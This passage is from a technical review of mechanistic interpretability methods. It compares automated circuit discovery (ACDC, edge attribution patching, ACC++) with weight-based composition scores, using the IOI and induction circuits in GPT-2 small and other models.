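Wang and colleagues chose each experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It searches a graph of the model's components, which has about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 are the head-to-head connections that a weight map also covers, and the rest involve MLPs, the input or the output. Because MLPs are separate nodes, an edge between two heads is only the direct route through the residual stream. An ACDC edge therefore matches a composition score more closely than Wang and colleagues' path patching does, since their method includes routes through MLPs.

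ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards. At each component it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces what each carries with its value from a counterfactual prompt. It then compares the model's predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $G$ the full model, ACDC deletes edge $e$ for good when

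$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H\setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau$$

ACDC's threshold $\tau$ determines the size of the final circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues report several weaknesses in ACDC. Because deletions accumulate, it tests each edge in a model that already lacks others, and in one of their experiments the order of testing changed the outcome. Results also depended on the replacement values. On two small transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. On IOI, when they used the logit difference as the criterion, ACDC missed the negative name movers because removing those heads raises that difference.

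ACDC is slow because it must run the model for every edge. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about five hours on an A100 graphics card to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It treats the metric $m$ as if it were a linear function of each reader's input $x_r$:

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m \approx (o_w' - o_w)^\top\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_r}$$

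One run on each prompt gives the difference in output for every writer, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every reader. Scoring each edge then takes one dot product. In *Query Circuits*, ACDC took five hours on a job that EAP finished in under ten seconds.

The approximation can fail badly where the model is far from linear, as in softmax. Suppose a reader head splits its attention between two positions, 0.99 and 0.01, and a patch would exactly reverse the two. Attention to the first position would fall by 0.98. But softmax is almost flat near 0.99, with a slope of 0.99 × 0.01, and the patch changes the score gap by about 9.2, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.09. An important connection could therefore drop out of the list.

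EAP-IG, a refinement that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and original inputs instead of taking it at one point. Mueller and colleagues use five points. EAP-IG is the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits.

### How the cheaper methods perform

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests how well such methods rank edges. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes from the top-ranked edges, replaces everything outside them with counterfactual values, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. The circuit-model distance is the average gap from the full model across sizes, so zero is best. The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a true edge outranks a false one, and guessing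 would give about 0.5.

| Method | Distance, IOI in GPT-2 small | Distance, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

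EAP-IG with varied inputs did best on average across the benchmark's tasks and models. Surprisingly, exact patching, which EAP approximates, sometimes did much worse. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. The second reason applies equally to EAP, so the first probably explains more of the gap.

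Apart from random ranking, information flow routes is the only method in the table that neither intervenes nor estimates the effect of an intervention. It includes an edge if the writer's output is similar to the reader's input. It does far worse than EAP on the distance measure, but that measure is computed by intervening, with the same kind of replacement whose effect EAP estimates. On the known circuit, where the right answer does not depend on any replacement, information flow routes ties with the version of EAP-IG that did best overall. This result comes from a single model, but it is a reason not to treat the distance scores as a neutral comparison of causal and non-causal methods.

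Later work improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged three versions of EAP with a slower method that learns which edges to keep. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for preserving or exceeding the model's performance, this combination scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. This method matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on IOI, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

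Results outside the benchmark are mixed. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models match parentheses, resorted to activation patching because EAP and similar shortcuts did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. But when *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) used circuits to choose which parts of a model to fine-tune, EAP clearly beat ACDC.

Two attribution methods can also disagree. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the top 200 edges from two methods overlapped by 42% on average (shared edges as a fraction of all edges on either list), compared with less than 6% expected by chance. Such lists are useful for finding candidate interactions, but a researcher who cares about a specific edge should patch it exactly, which takes only a few runs.

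Ranking heads cannot replace testing the edges between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only those ACDC had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which means that much of that accuracy came from the unselected connections. The same caution applies to *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which scores sets of components together because scores for single components miss backups and other joint effects. Its method beats EAP-IG at finding heads whose removal damages a task, in models up to Llama-3.1 8B, but it ranks heads and doesn't identify which writer feeds which reader.

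### The advocates' argument

Researchers who favour interventions hold that an interaction is functional only if changing it changes what the model does. On this view, a composition score, an attention pattern or a correlation between two heads can suggest an interaction, but only an experiment on the running model can confirm one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn this into a formal test. A hypothesis names the paths through the model that matter for some behaviour. The researcher feeds the original prompt $x$ along those paths and a counterfactual prompt $x'$ along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. The average unexplained effect measures how far it does:

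$$\mathrm{AUE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[\,\delta\big(G(x),\,G_H(x,x')\big)\big]$$

$G$ is the model, $G_H$ is the model with counterfactual input on the supposedly unimportant paths, and $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs. Dividing by the effect of replacing the whole input puts hypotheses on a common scale. On the number prompts, the hypothesis that only L8H8 and L9H1 of the 144 heads matter recovered 72.8% of the model's behaviour, and a hypothesis with eight heads recovered 98.0%.

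Patching can also test claims based on the weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an attention layer that reads from a different subspace than an earlier layer writes to, which is what a very low composition score indicates. This suggests the hypothesis that the path between the two layers is unimportant, which patching can reject.

The need for such a test is clearest where a plausible signal proved misleading. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to attend strongly on the same texts, then set each group's output to zero and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. In two ordinary models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, all four groups passed, one of them weakly. The strongest result came from removing a group of ten heads in OLMo, which cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while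 removing random groups slightly improved the model's predictions.

The fifth group came from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The grouping was statistically sound, about three standard deviations better than what Xu obtained by splitting the texts at random. Yet removing the group's 22 heads improved the model's predictions, and the improvement was larger on texts Xu had not used to find the group. Heads can be active together because something earlier activates them all, even if they do nothing useful together.

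Xu found a similar mismatch during training between heads' attention patterns and the effects of removing those heads. Early in training, Pythia 1B had heads that attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo 1B, removing heads that would later attend to the first token hurt accuracy even before they developed that pattern.

Xu concludes that a signal that takes little compute can suggest a hypothesis, but ablation is needed to confirm it. The experiments support this for the signals tested, but none of those was a weight score, and Xu removed whole groups of heads rather than single connections. One of the four passes is also weaker than it looks, because the intact OLMo model got only 1% of the artificial induction prompts right, so ablation could hardly lower its performance. Xu also acknowledges that zeroing is a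 harsh form of ablation and that a gentler one might reverse the contrast between OLMoE and the other models.

If we accept the advocates' definition of "functional" as "changes behaviour when altered", interventions are necessarily the right test, and a weight score can at best predict their outcome well. Someone who starts from the weights could reply that behaviour is always measured on some set of prompts, and that a connection may matter only on others. Even on the right prompts, a null result does not rule out that the connection matters, since another head may compensate for the change.

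### What a patching result covers

Every patching result is an average of the form

$$E = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim D}\big[\,m(x;\; o_w \to o_w') - m(x)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompt pairs, $o_w'$ the replacement for what the writer sends to the reader, and $m$ the metric. Change any of the three and the result may change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that path patching doesn't support claims about prompts outside the tested distribution. A path may have no effect on the chosen prompts only because they share some regularity, or because another path happens to cancel its effect. An effect on one pair of prompts is enough to show that a connection can carry influence, but no number of null results can rule that out.

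The replacement value limits what a patching test can detect. Wang and colleagues used the same template in both prompts, so a connection that carries only grammatical information would have nearly the same value in each. Patching it would barely change the output, even if the model needed that connection to produce a name at all.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can miss some of a patch's effects. It stays the same if the patch raises or lowers both names' logits equally, and averaging it over prompts can hide large effects because increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging. They point out that Wang and colleagues instead compared two averages when checking how well the whole IOI circuit reproduces the model. The circuit's average logit difference came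 within 13% of the full model's, but that figure alone doesn't show how closely the two agree on any single sentence.

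## The case for combining weights with the activations of each prompt

A third approach, besides weight scores and interventions, uses the weights to identify possible channels and then checks which of them carry a signal on each prompt.

A small example shows why the weights alone can't settle this. Suppose each head has a single direction. The writer reads along $b$ and writes along $a$, so its OV matrix is $a\,b^\top$. The reader looks for $a$ in the query and $h$ in the key, so its QK matrix is $8\,a\,h^\top$. All three vectors have length one. The writer writes exactly what the reader looks for, so the composition score for Q-composition is 1, the highest possible value, on every prompt. The writer's contribution to the reader's attention score is

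$$t_{ij} = \tfrac18\,(W_{OV}^{w}u_i)^\top W_{QK}^{r}\,x_j = (b^\top u_i)(h^\top x_j)$$

where $u_i$ is again what the writer takes in. Let $h^\top x_j$ be 2 at "Mary" and 0 at every other position. Two prompts might then give, at "Mary":

$$\text{Prompt 1:}\quad b^\top u_i = 3, \quad t_{ij} = 3 \times 2 = 6$$

$$\text{Prompt 2:}\quad b^\top u_i = 0, \quad t_{ij} = 0 \times 2 = 0$$

On the first prompt, the writer head multiplies the attention on Mary relative to any other position by $e^6$, or about 400, but on the second prompt it contributes nothing.

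A real reader in GPT-2 small has up to 64 such pairs of directions. Singular value decomposition gives $W_{QK}^{r} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, g_k h_k^\top$, with $g_k$ on the query side and $h_k$ on the key side. If $o_i$ is the writer's output, its contribution is

$$t_{ij} = \tfrac18 \sum_k \sigma_k\,(g_k^\top o_i)(h_k^\top x_j)$$

The two dot products change from prompt to prompt, while the singular values and directions stay the same. Anyone with the activations from a run can compute this direct contribution without patching.

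### Sparse attention decomposition

Franco and Crovella used this sum in 2024 to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They looked at cases where a head puts more than half of its attention on one earlier token, and split the attention score for that token into its terms. Typically, a few terms were large and positive, and the rest, some positive and some negative, roughly cancelled.

Their rule treats the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four are noise because they add up to −0.5, and including the 3 would make the sum positive. The 6 and the 3 are signal. In GPT-2 small, the rule usually leaves 20 or fewer terms as signal, and often only two or three.

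Next, they project each earlier head's output onto the directions in this remaining set $S$ and estimate its contribution through the query as

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; g_k^\top o_i$$

Using the square root of the singular value on each side splits it evenly between the query and key sides. Franco and Crovella found that the relevant directions change with the input. A composition score cannot reflect this because it is computed from the weights alone. Merullo and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, in their decomposed composition scores, but picked the directions by hand.

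The method assumes that a head's singular directions match the features it responds to. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because one could split the same score into terms in many other ways. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested the assumption in a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and whose features they could observe directly. They trained an attention head to respond when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding directions matched the two features.

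They also prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly over all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. In a larger toy model, the match held for 20 pairs of features at once. Each pair had a different target strength, which helps because singular directions are unique only when their singular values differ. The features of GPT-2 and Pythia can't be observed directly, so the researchers instead tested whether these models' attention scores split into a few large terms, as they should if the directions match features. The scores do split this way, but something else could also make them sparse.

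### ACC++, step by step

A 2025 method named attention-causal communication (ACC) built on the 2024 decomposition, and Franco and colleagues refined it into ACC++. For a single reader and prompt, ACC++ works as follows:

1. Choose a position $i$ where the reader forms its query and a position $s$ that it attends to.
2. Decompose the reader's QK matrix into singular directions.
3. Project the output of every earlier component (the token embedding, heads and MLPs) onto each direction. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
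4. Compute what each candidate adds to the attention score of every position the reader could attend to.
5. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight at $s$.
6. Remove them in that order, recomputing the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.

L9H9 has 118 earlier components if we count the embedding once, so step 3 produces 7,552 candidates. The search runs separately for the query side and the key side. On the key side, removing a candidate removes it from every position at once.

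The ranking uses integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does, but applies them to one head's softmax instead of the whole model. Let $c_j$ be what a candidate adds to the score of position $j$, and let $p_j(\alpha)$ be the attention weight there if we multiply all scores by $\alpha$. The candidate's rank depends on

$$I = \int_0^1 p_s(\alpha)\Big(c_s - \sum_j p_j(\alpha)\,c_j\Big)\,d\alpha$$

The bracket is the candidate's contribution at $s$ minus its weighted average over all positions. It is zero if the candidate raises every score equally, and positive for "Mary" if the candidate lowers the score of the first "John" and leaves that of "Mary" unchanged. The ranking can therefore detect S-inhibition heads.

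The threshold is $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of positions the reader could attend to. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set $k$ to 2.5. At the fifteenth token, the threshold is therefore 0.167, while even attention would give each position 0.067. They chose $k$ from a bend in the distribution of attention weights and call this a heuristic. A lower $k$ produces a larger graph.

ACC++ traces a whole circuit by starting from the components that directly affect the answer and repeating the search on each attention head it reaches. It needs one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. Because it removes candidates cumulatively, it can also handle redundancy within a reader's input. If two writers supply the same signal and either is enough to keep the attention in place, patching them one at a time might show no effect, but ACC++ has to remove both to change the attention.

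The method also avoids the problem that rotary position encoding causes for weight scores. The positions in a given prompt are known, so Franco and colleagues apply the rotations to the stream vectors and keep a single QK matrix per head. They prove that this gives the correct attention score if the query and key matrices have full rank.

ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Its edges also account only for where heads attend, so they cover Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. ACC++ can therefore link duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads only if the duplicate-token heads affect where the S-inhibition heads attend.

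### Smaller graphs

ACC selects directions and components separately and uses a linear approximation of softmax. ACC++ evaluates every combination of direction and component and computes the exact softmax, which leaves far fewer edges. The table shows the average number of edges per prompt.

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
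| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Completing a year with a larger number | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |

Most of the remaining signals use a single singular direction. The edges that ACC++ drops were unnecessary by the attention criterion, since removing the edges it keeps is enough to push attention below the threshold. But ACC++ optimizes for that criterion, so the criterion isn't an independent check.

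Comparison with known circuits is a more independent test. Franco and colleagues measured precision and recall against reference circuits and report that ACC++ does about as well as ACC, and that its results are consistent with those of ACDC, EAP and another patching-based method. They plot the scores but don't list them. The reference circuit for IOI comes from patching, so the result supports the claim that ACC++ finds much the same circuit as patching, but it can't show whether the extra edges are mistakes or connections that patching missed.

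Franco and colleagues also used one language model to describe each signal and another to check whether the description fitted. The second model could distinguish a signal's strongest examples from random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is an easy test, since a vague description can pass it.

### The same task with different signals

If the prompt determines which channels carry signals, circuits for the same task should vary between prompts. To test this, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, then compared the circuits by the fraction of edges and singular directions they shared.

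In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups, one for prompts that name the indirect object first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and one for prompts that name the subject first. Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed only a weak tendency to separate by name order.

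Part of Pythia's grouping by wording could come from the method, because the threshold depends on a token's position and the wordings differ in length. The method is less likely to explain all of it, since the same rule produced no such grouping in GPT-2. The text itself may also explain one difference in Pythia. "Commuting to the station" adds a second "to", and circuits for that wording use L4H5 an extra time, apparently to mark which "to" precedes the recipient.

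The two GPT-2 groups share many heads. One of them, L5H9, receives nearly the same signals in a typical circuit from each group. But for L9H9, a name mover head, the signals reaching the queries have negative cosine similarity between the two groups, and the signals reaching the keys are nearly unrelated.

Franco and colleagues examined the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to", and L9H9 then attends to "Kelly". In prompts where the indirect object comes first, this cue would point to the wrong name, and L9H9 instead receives more general signals about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers call such interpretations suggestive, but the signals differ between the two kinds of prompt however they are labeled.

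Wang and colleagues drew their prompts from both name orders, so an average patching effect on L9H9 can mix two mechanisms. A composition score depends only on the weights, so it is the same for both mechanisms.

The grouping was sharper when Franco and colleagues compared edges together with their singular directions than when they compared only heads and MLPs. They found a similar pattern across languages when they traced English IOI prompts and their Spanish, French and Portuguese translations in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLPs appeared in all four languages, but the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Gemma-2 2B also reused components, and its circuits grouped by language.

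In mGPT, related languages had more similar circuits. Circuit distance correlated with a measure of syntactic distance (0.83) and with one of historical relatedness (0.88), though these correlations are based on only six pairs of languages. In Gemma-2 2B, the same two measures also correlated with circuit distance, but the other four measures tested showed no significant correlation.

### One head with two roles in one prompt

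A head's role can change even within a prompt. One example comes from a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs, trained on web text and Python code. Python functions often include a docstring, a comment that may list the function's arguments in order. If a function takes the arguments `load, size, files, last`, and the docstring has covered `load` and `size`, the next argument should be `files`.

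L1H4 takes part in this prediction twice:

- In the function's definition, L1H4 attends from the comma after `size` back to `size` and copies the name to the comma's position. L2H0 then moves it to the position of `files`.
- In the docstring, each argument follows the word "param". At the last "param", L1H4 acts as an induction head: it attends to `size`, which followed the previous "param", and copies that name to the current position.

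L3H0 and L3H6 then attend from the last "param" to `files`, because their queries there and their keys at `files` both contain `size`. They copy `files` into the prediction. L1H4 thus feeds their queries directly and their keys through L2H0.

The researchers who traced this circuit found both roles by patching, replacing head outputs with those from prompts that had different argument names. L1H4 mattered at both positions. When they kept eight heads, including L1H4, and replaced all the others, the model chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing.

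They also tested L1H4 on short sequences that began and ended with the same token, with three random words between. When that token was "param", the head attended mostly to the word after the first "param", which is induction. When it was a comma, the head attended to itself and the last few tokens. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended to the start of the text and was effectively inactive. But the current token doesn't fully determine the head's role, because a comma triggered induction in a sequence that also contained an equals sign.

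A follow-up study tested whether these roles matter by forcing L1H4 to attend only to the start of the text at one position. The share of correct top predictions fell from 93% to 25% on prompts that required induction, and from 100% to 80% on prompts where the head attends to recent tokens. In a third role, where L1H4 attends from one line's indentation to a deeper indentation, the share fell from 100% to 4%.

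The docstring study doesn't compare its patching results with weight scores. Its composition scores also come from patching, and they measure how much a later head's output changes when it receives an earlier head's output from another prompt. A score computed from weights for Q-composition between L1H4 and L3H0 would be the same on every prompt, whether or not L1H4 was copying an argument name.

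### Related methods

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) also traces circuits from a single run, but includes the values. The method treats attention and MLPs as lookups, in which a score selects a stored value. It starts from the prediction or any chosen component and works backwards, dividing credit among the earlier components that contributed to the score or the value. It produces a list of paths back to the input tokens and labels every step into a head as Q-, K- or V-composition.

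Chen and colleagues recovered three known connections in GPT-2 small using 100 IOI prompts. For each reader, they ranked the writers by credit and noted where the top head from the expected group placed.

| Connection | Median rank | Share of tests in which the method found it |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name mover queries | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition values | 1 | 95% |
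| Previous-token heads to induction keys | 3 | 98% |

These are good results, but the test was restricted in ways that favored the method. For each connection, the researchers considered only the kind of composition already known to be involved, because early heads and MLPs otherwise accumulate credit from the sheer number of paths. They also excluded heads in layer 0, which removes L0H1, a duplicate-token head with one of the strongest effects in path patching. The method always splits credit equally among queries, keys and values, so it can rank writers within one kind of composition but doesn't measure which kind matters most.

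Kamath and colleagues use QK attributions to split an attention score by feature instead of by writer and singular direction. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses the residual stream as a sum of a few interpretable features. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of query-side and key-side features, plus bias and error terms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads involved, a "Mary" feature in the query matches a feature for the token after "Mary" in the key, and a feature for names of aunts or uncles in the query matches the same feature in the key. The two matches contribute independently, so a reader head may use more than one channel even on one prompt. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions.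 Someone has to inspect the other positions by hand to see why the head didn't attend to them, whereas ACC++ includes that competition in its ranking. The attributions alone also don't show which earlier head supplied a feature, so Kamath and colleagues separately compute how much each head contributes to each link between features in adjacent layers.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, then trains a mask that keeps or suppresses each direction. Training rewards predictions close to the original model's and penalizes the number of directions kept. For IOI, the mask keeps about 9% of the directions, and accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The paper identifies separate directions in L9H6, a name mover head, for distinguishing names from actions, highlighting names, and marking the start of the text.

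Ahmad and colleagues train one mask for a whole task, so their result can't show differences between IOI prompts. They also treat each matrix separately, so the mask shows which directions within a head matter but not which earlier component writes to them.

### Which results come from rerunning the model

Franco and colleagues describe the signals ACC++ selects as causal for attention. This is true in the narrow sense that removing them from the attention formula would bring the chosen weight below the threshold, given the rest of the reader's input. The calculation subtracts each signal's contribution from the scores and applies softmax again. It does not rerun the model, so the layer normalization scale, the reader's values and everything in later layers stay the same.

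Removing a signal also replaces it with zero along one direction, so ACC++ may select a constant that the writer adds along that direction on every prompt.

Some of the studies also reran the model with a change in place:

| Result | What the researchers changed | What they recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| ACC++ edges (Franco and colleagues) | Signals into one reader | That reader's attention |
| ACC++ signals on IOI (Franco and colleagues) | Selected signals in the residual stream | The model's performance |
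| Path decomposition (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Component knockouts (Chen and colleagues) | One component's output, as later attention or MLP layers receive it | The model's predictions |
| QK attributions (Kamath and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Feature steering (Kamath and colleagues) | Features entering selected heads' queries or keys | Attention and the model's answer |
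| Direction masks (Ahmad and colleagues) | Many directions at once | The model's predictions |

Franco and colleagues removed or strengthened selected signals in all three models and measured performance on IOI. These interventions often had a substantial effect, while interventions on random signals had much less. They changed the residual stream only slightly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after, so the effect probably doesn't come from putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. This is good evidence that many of the signals affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that every edge in a traced circuit does.

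Chen and colleagues ran their knockouts on five Pythia models with ordinary text. They subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers and compared the damage with the component's total score. The rank correlation among components in the same layer averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. The scores therefore predict how much a component matters to later attention as a whole, but the test doesn't isolate its effect on any one later head.

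Kamath and colleagues tested feature interactions by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature during a run. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of the heads that check such statements, those heads' attention shifted and the answer changed to "No". In another test, they weakened a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, and the model stopped repeating the name "Sally". When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate, which a calculation inside a single attention formula can't detect.

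In one case, the results of a decomposition and an intervention appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that duplicate-token heads rank first among the heads feeding the induction heads' queries on IOI prompts, and they appeared in every test. Wang and colleagues had patched the paths into those queries and found no significant effect. Both results could be right, because the top-ranked head may still contribute little to the query, or it may change an induction head's attention without affecting the answer. Patching the same connection and measuring the induction heads' attention directly would help distinguish these explanations.

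## Do the two methods agree on induction?

Weight scores and interventions are most likely to agree on induction, because an induction head relies on information that an earlier head has written. Any model that performs induction must therefore contain a connection between heads, and both methods should be able to find it.

### Two-layer models

In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the K-composition scores indicate that a first-layer head feeds into the induction heads. This head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

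A composition score measures only how large a matrix product is, so Elhage and colleagues also checked what the product does. They expanded it into a matrix over pairs of tokens:

$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{r}\, W_{OV}^{w}\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ holds the embedding vector of every token. The entry in row $b$ and column $a$ shows how strongly the induction head at token $b$ tends to attend to a position whose preceding token is $a$. Induction needs large positive entries where $a$ and $b$ are the same token, which tend to make the matrix's eigenvalues positive. For all the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. A high composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so they are separate evidence that the channel serves induction, although both measures are computed from the weights.

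The path ablation in the same paper does not test this connection. Elhage and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, which preserves everything the first-layer heads do to the second layer's attention, so the ablation removes only V-composition. Its small effect confirms the low V-composition scores but leaves the high K-composition scores untested. They warn that the result has no bearing on Q- or K-composition. They mention that a variant of the procedure could isolate either one, but report no such experiment.

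Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did test the key connection, in another two-layer model without MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify L0H0 as a previous-token head and L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads. They then ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and recorded how much patching changed the loss on each token. Replacing everything that passes through the two induction heads with activations from an unrelated text changed the loss by 0.702 on average. A hypothesis explains 100% of this effect if keeping only the paths it includes leaves the loss on every token unchanged.

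| Version | Paths kept into the induction heads | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Queries and values directly from the token at each position; keys only from L0H0 | 28.2% |
| Positional | Adds the same tokens' routes through any first-layer head; limits keys to the preceding token, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Lets queries use the last three tokens, and keys the three tokens before the attended one | 55.2% |
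| Final | Adds the attended token itself to the keys of L1H5 | 73.5% |

The initial version of the hypothesis, the textbook account of induction, explains little more than a quarter of what these heads do, but that figure combines errors in the queries, keys and values. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restricted only the keys, with L0H0 as their sole source, the hypothesis explained 53.3%. The connection that a K-composition score should detect therefore preserves about half of the effect, and the rest depends on other information in the keys.

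Some of that other information comes from heads that attend further back. L0H6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let an induction head match a phrase instead of a single word. Elhage and colleagues' corrected composition diagram shows the same kind of connection. A weight score and a patching experiment therefore agree on a connection that the simplest theory omits.

The remaining shortfall has more to do with L1H5, which also copies words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. The long version left 24% of the effect unexplained on text where induction helps, and 54% on text where copying any earlier token helps. The induction account therefore explains induction better than it explains everything these two heads do.

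This agreement is between two separately trained models, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not report composition scores for their model. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed scores for a third two-layer model and compared them with the projection kernel. The kernel measures how much the writer's output subspace overlaps the subspace from which the reader forms its keys, and it ignores singular values.

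Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The projection kernel was large for the connections from both previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those two connections, and it was also relatively high for many other pairs. They conclude that the kernel captures the relationship more clearly.

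That conclusion depends on both connections being real, and neither was tested by ablation. The projection kernel was also small for every connection into the second induction head. If that head does perform induction, it must get its information from somewhere, so the kernel may be missing a connection too.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used ablation to test this kind of wiring in a two-layer transformer they had trained. Each training sequence contained two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and all eight second-layer heads behaved at least somewhat like induction heads.

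In ablations, each of the three previous-token heads was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, and the connections between the two kinds of head are many-to-many. This makes it more plausible that both connections marked by the projection kernel are real, although the evidence comes from a different model trained on an artificial task.

Ablating heads one at a time was less informative. Removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other barely reduced it. Yet accuracy was 98% both with that head alone and with only the other seven. Singh and colleagues caution against relying on removal alone, since it can make a working component look irrelevant when others do the same job.

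### L4H11 in GPT-2 small

Wang identified the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small by their attention on repeated random tokens: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Between 60 and 84 earlier heads could write to each of them. L4H11, a previous-token head, has the highest K-composition score with all five, which makes it a clear candidate for the main writer.

The five rankings are not independent, so a coincidence like this is less unlikely than it would otherwise be. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L4H11's output overlaps strongly with the key subspaces of many later heads, as does L4H7's. L4H11's top rank is therefore good evidence of a channel from it to the induction heads, but weaker evidence that the channel is specific to induction.

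A causal intervention also identifies L4H11. When Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit, they patched each earlier head's path into the keys of the induction heads at the word after the first "John", where a previous-token head should have recorded the name. They took the replacement from a prompt with different names, so the key would no longer match the second "John". Patching L4H11 and L2H2 had the largest effects, and both heads attend mainly to the previous token.

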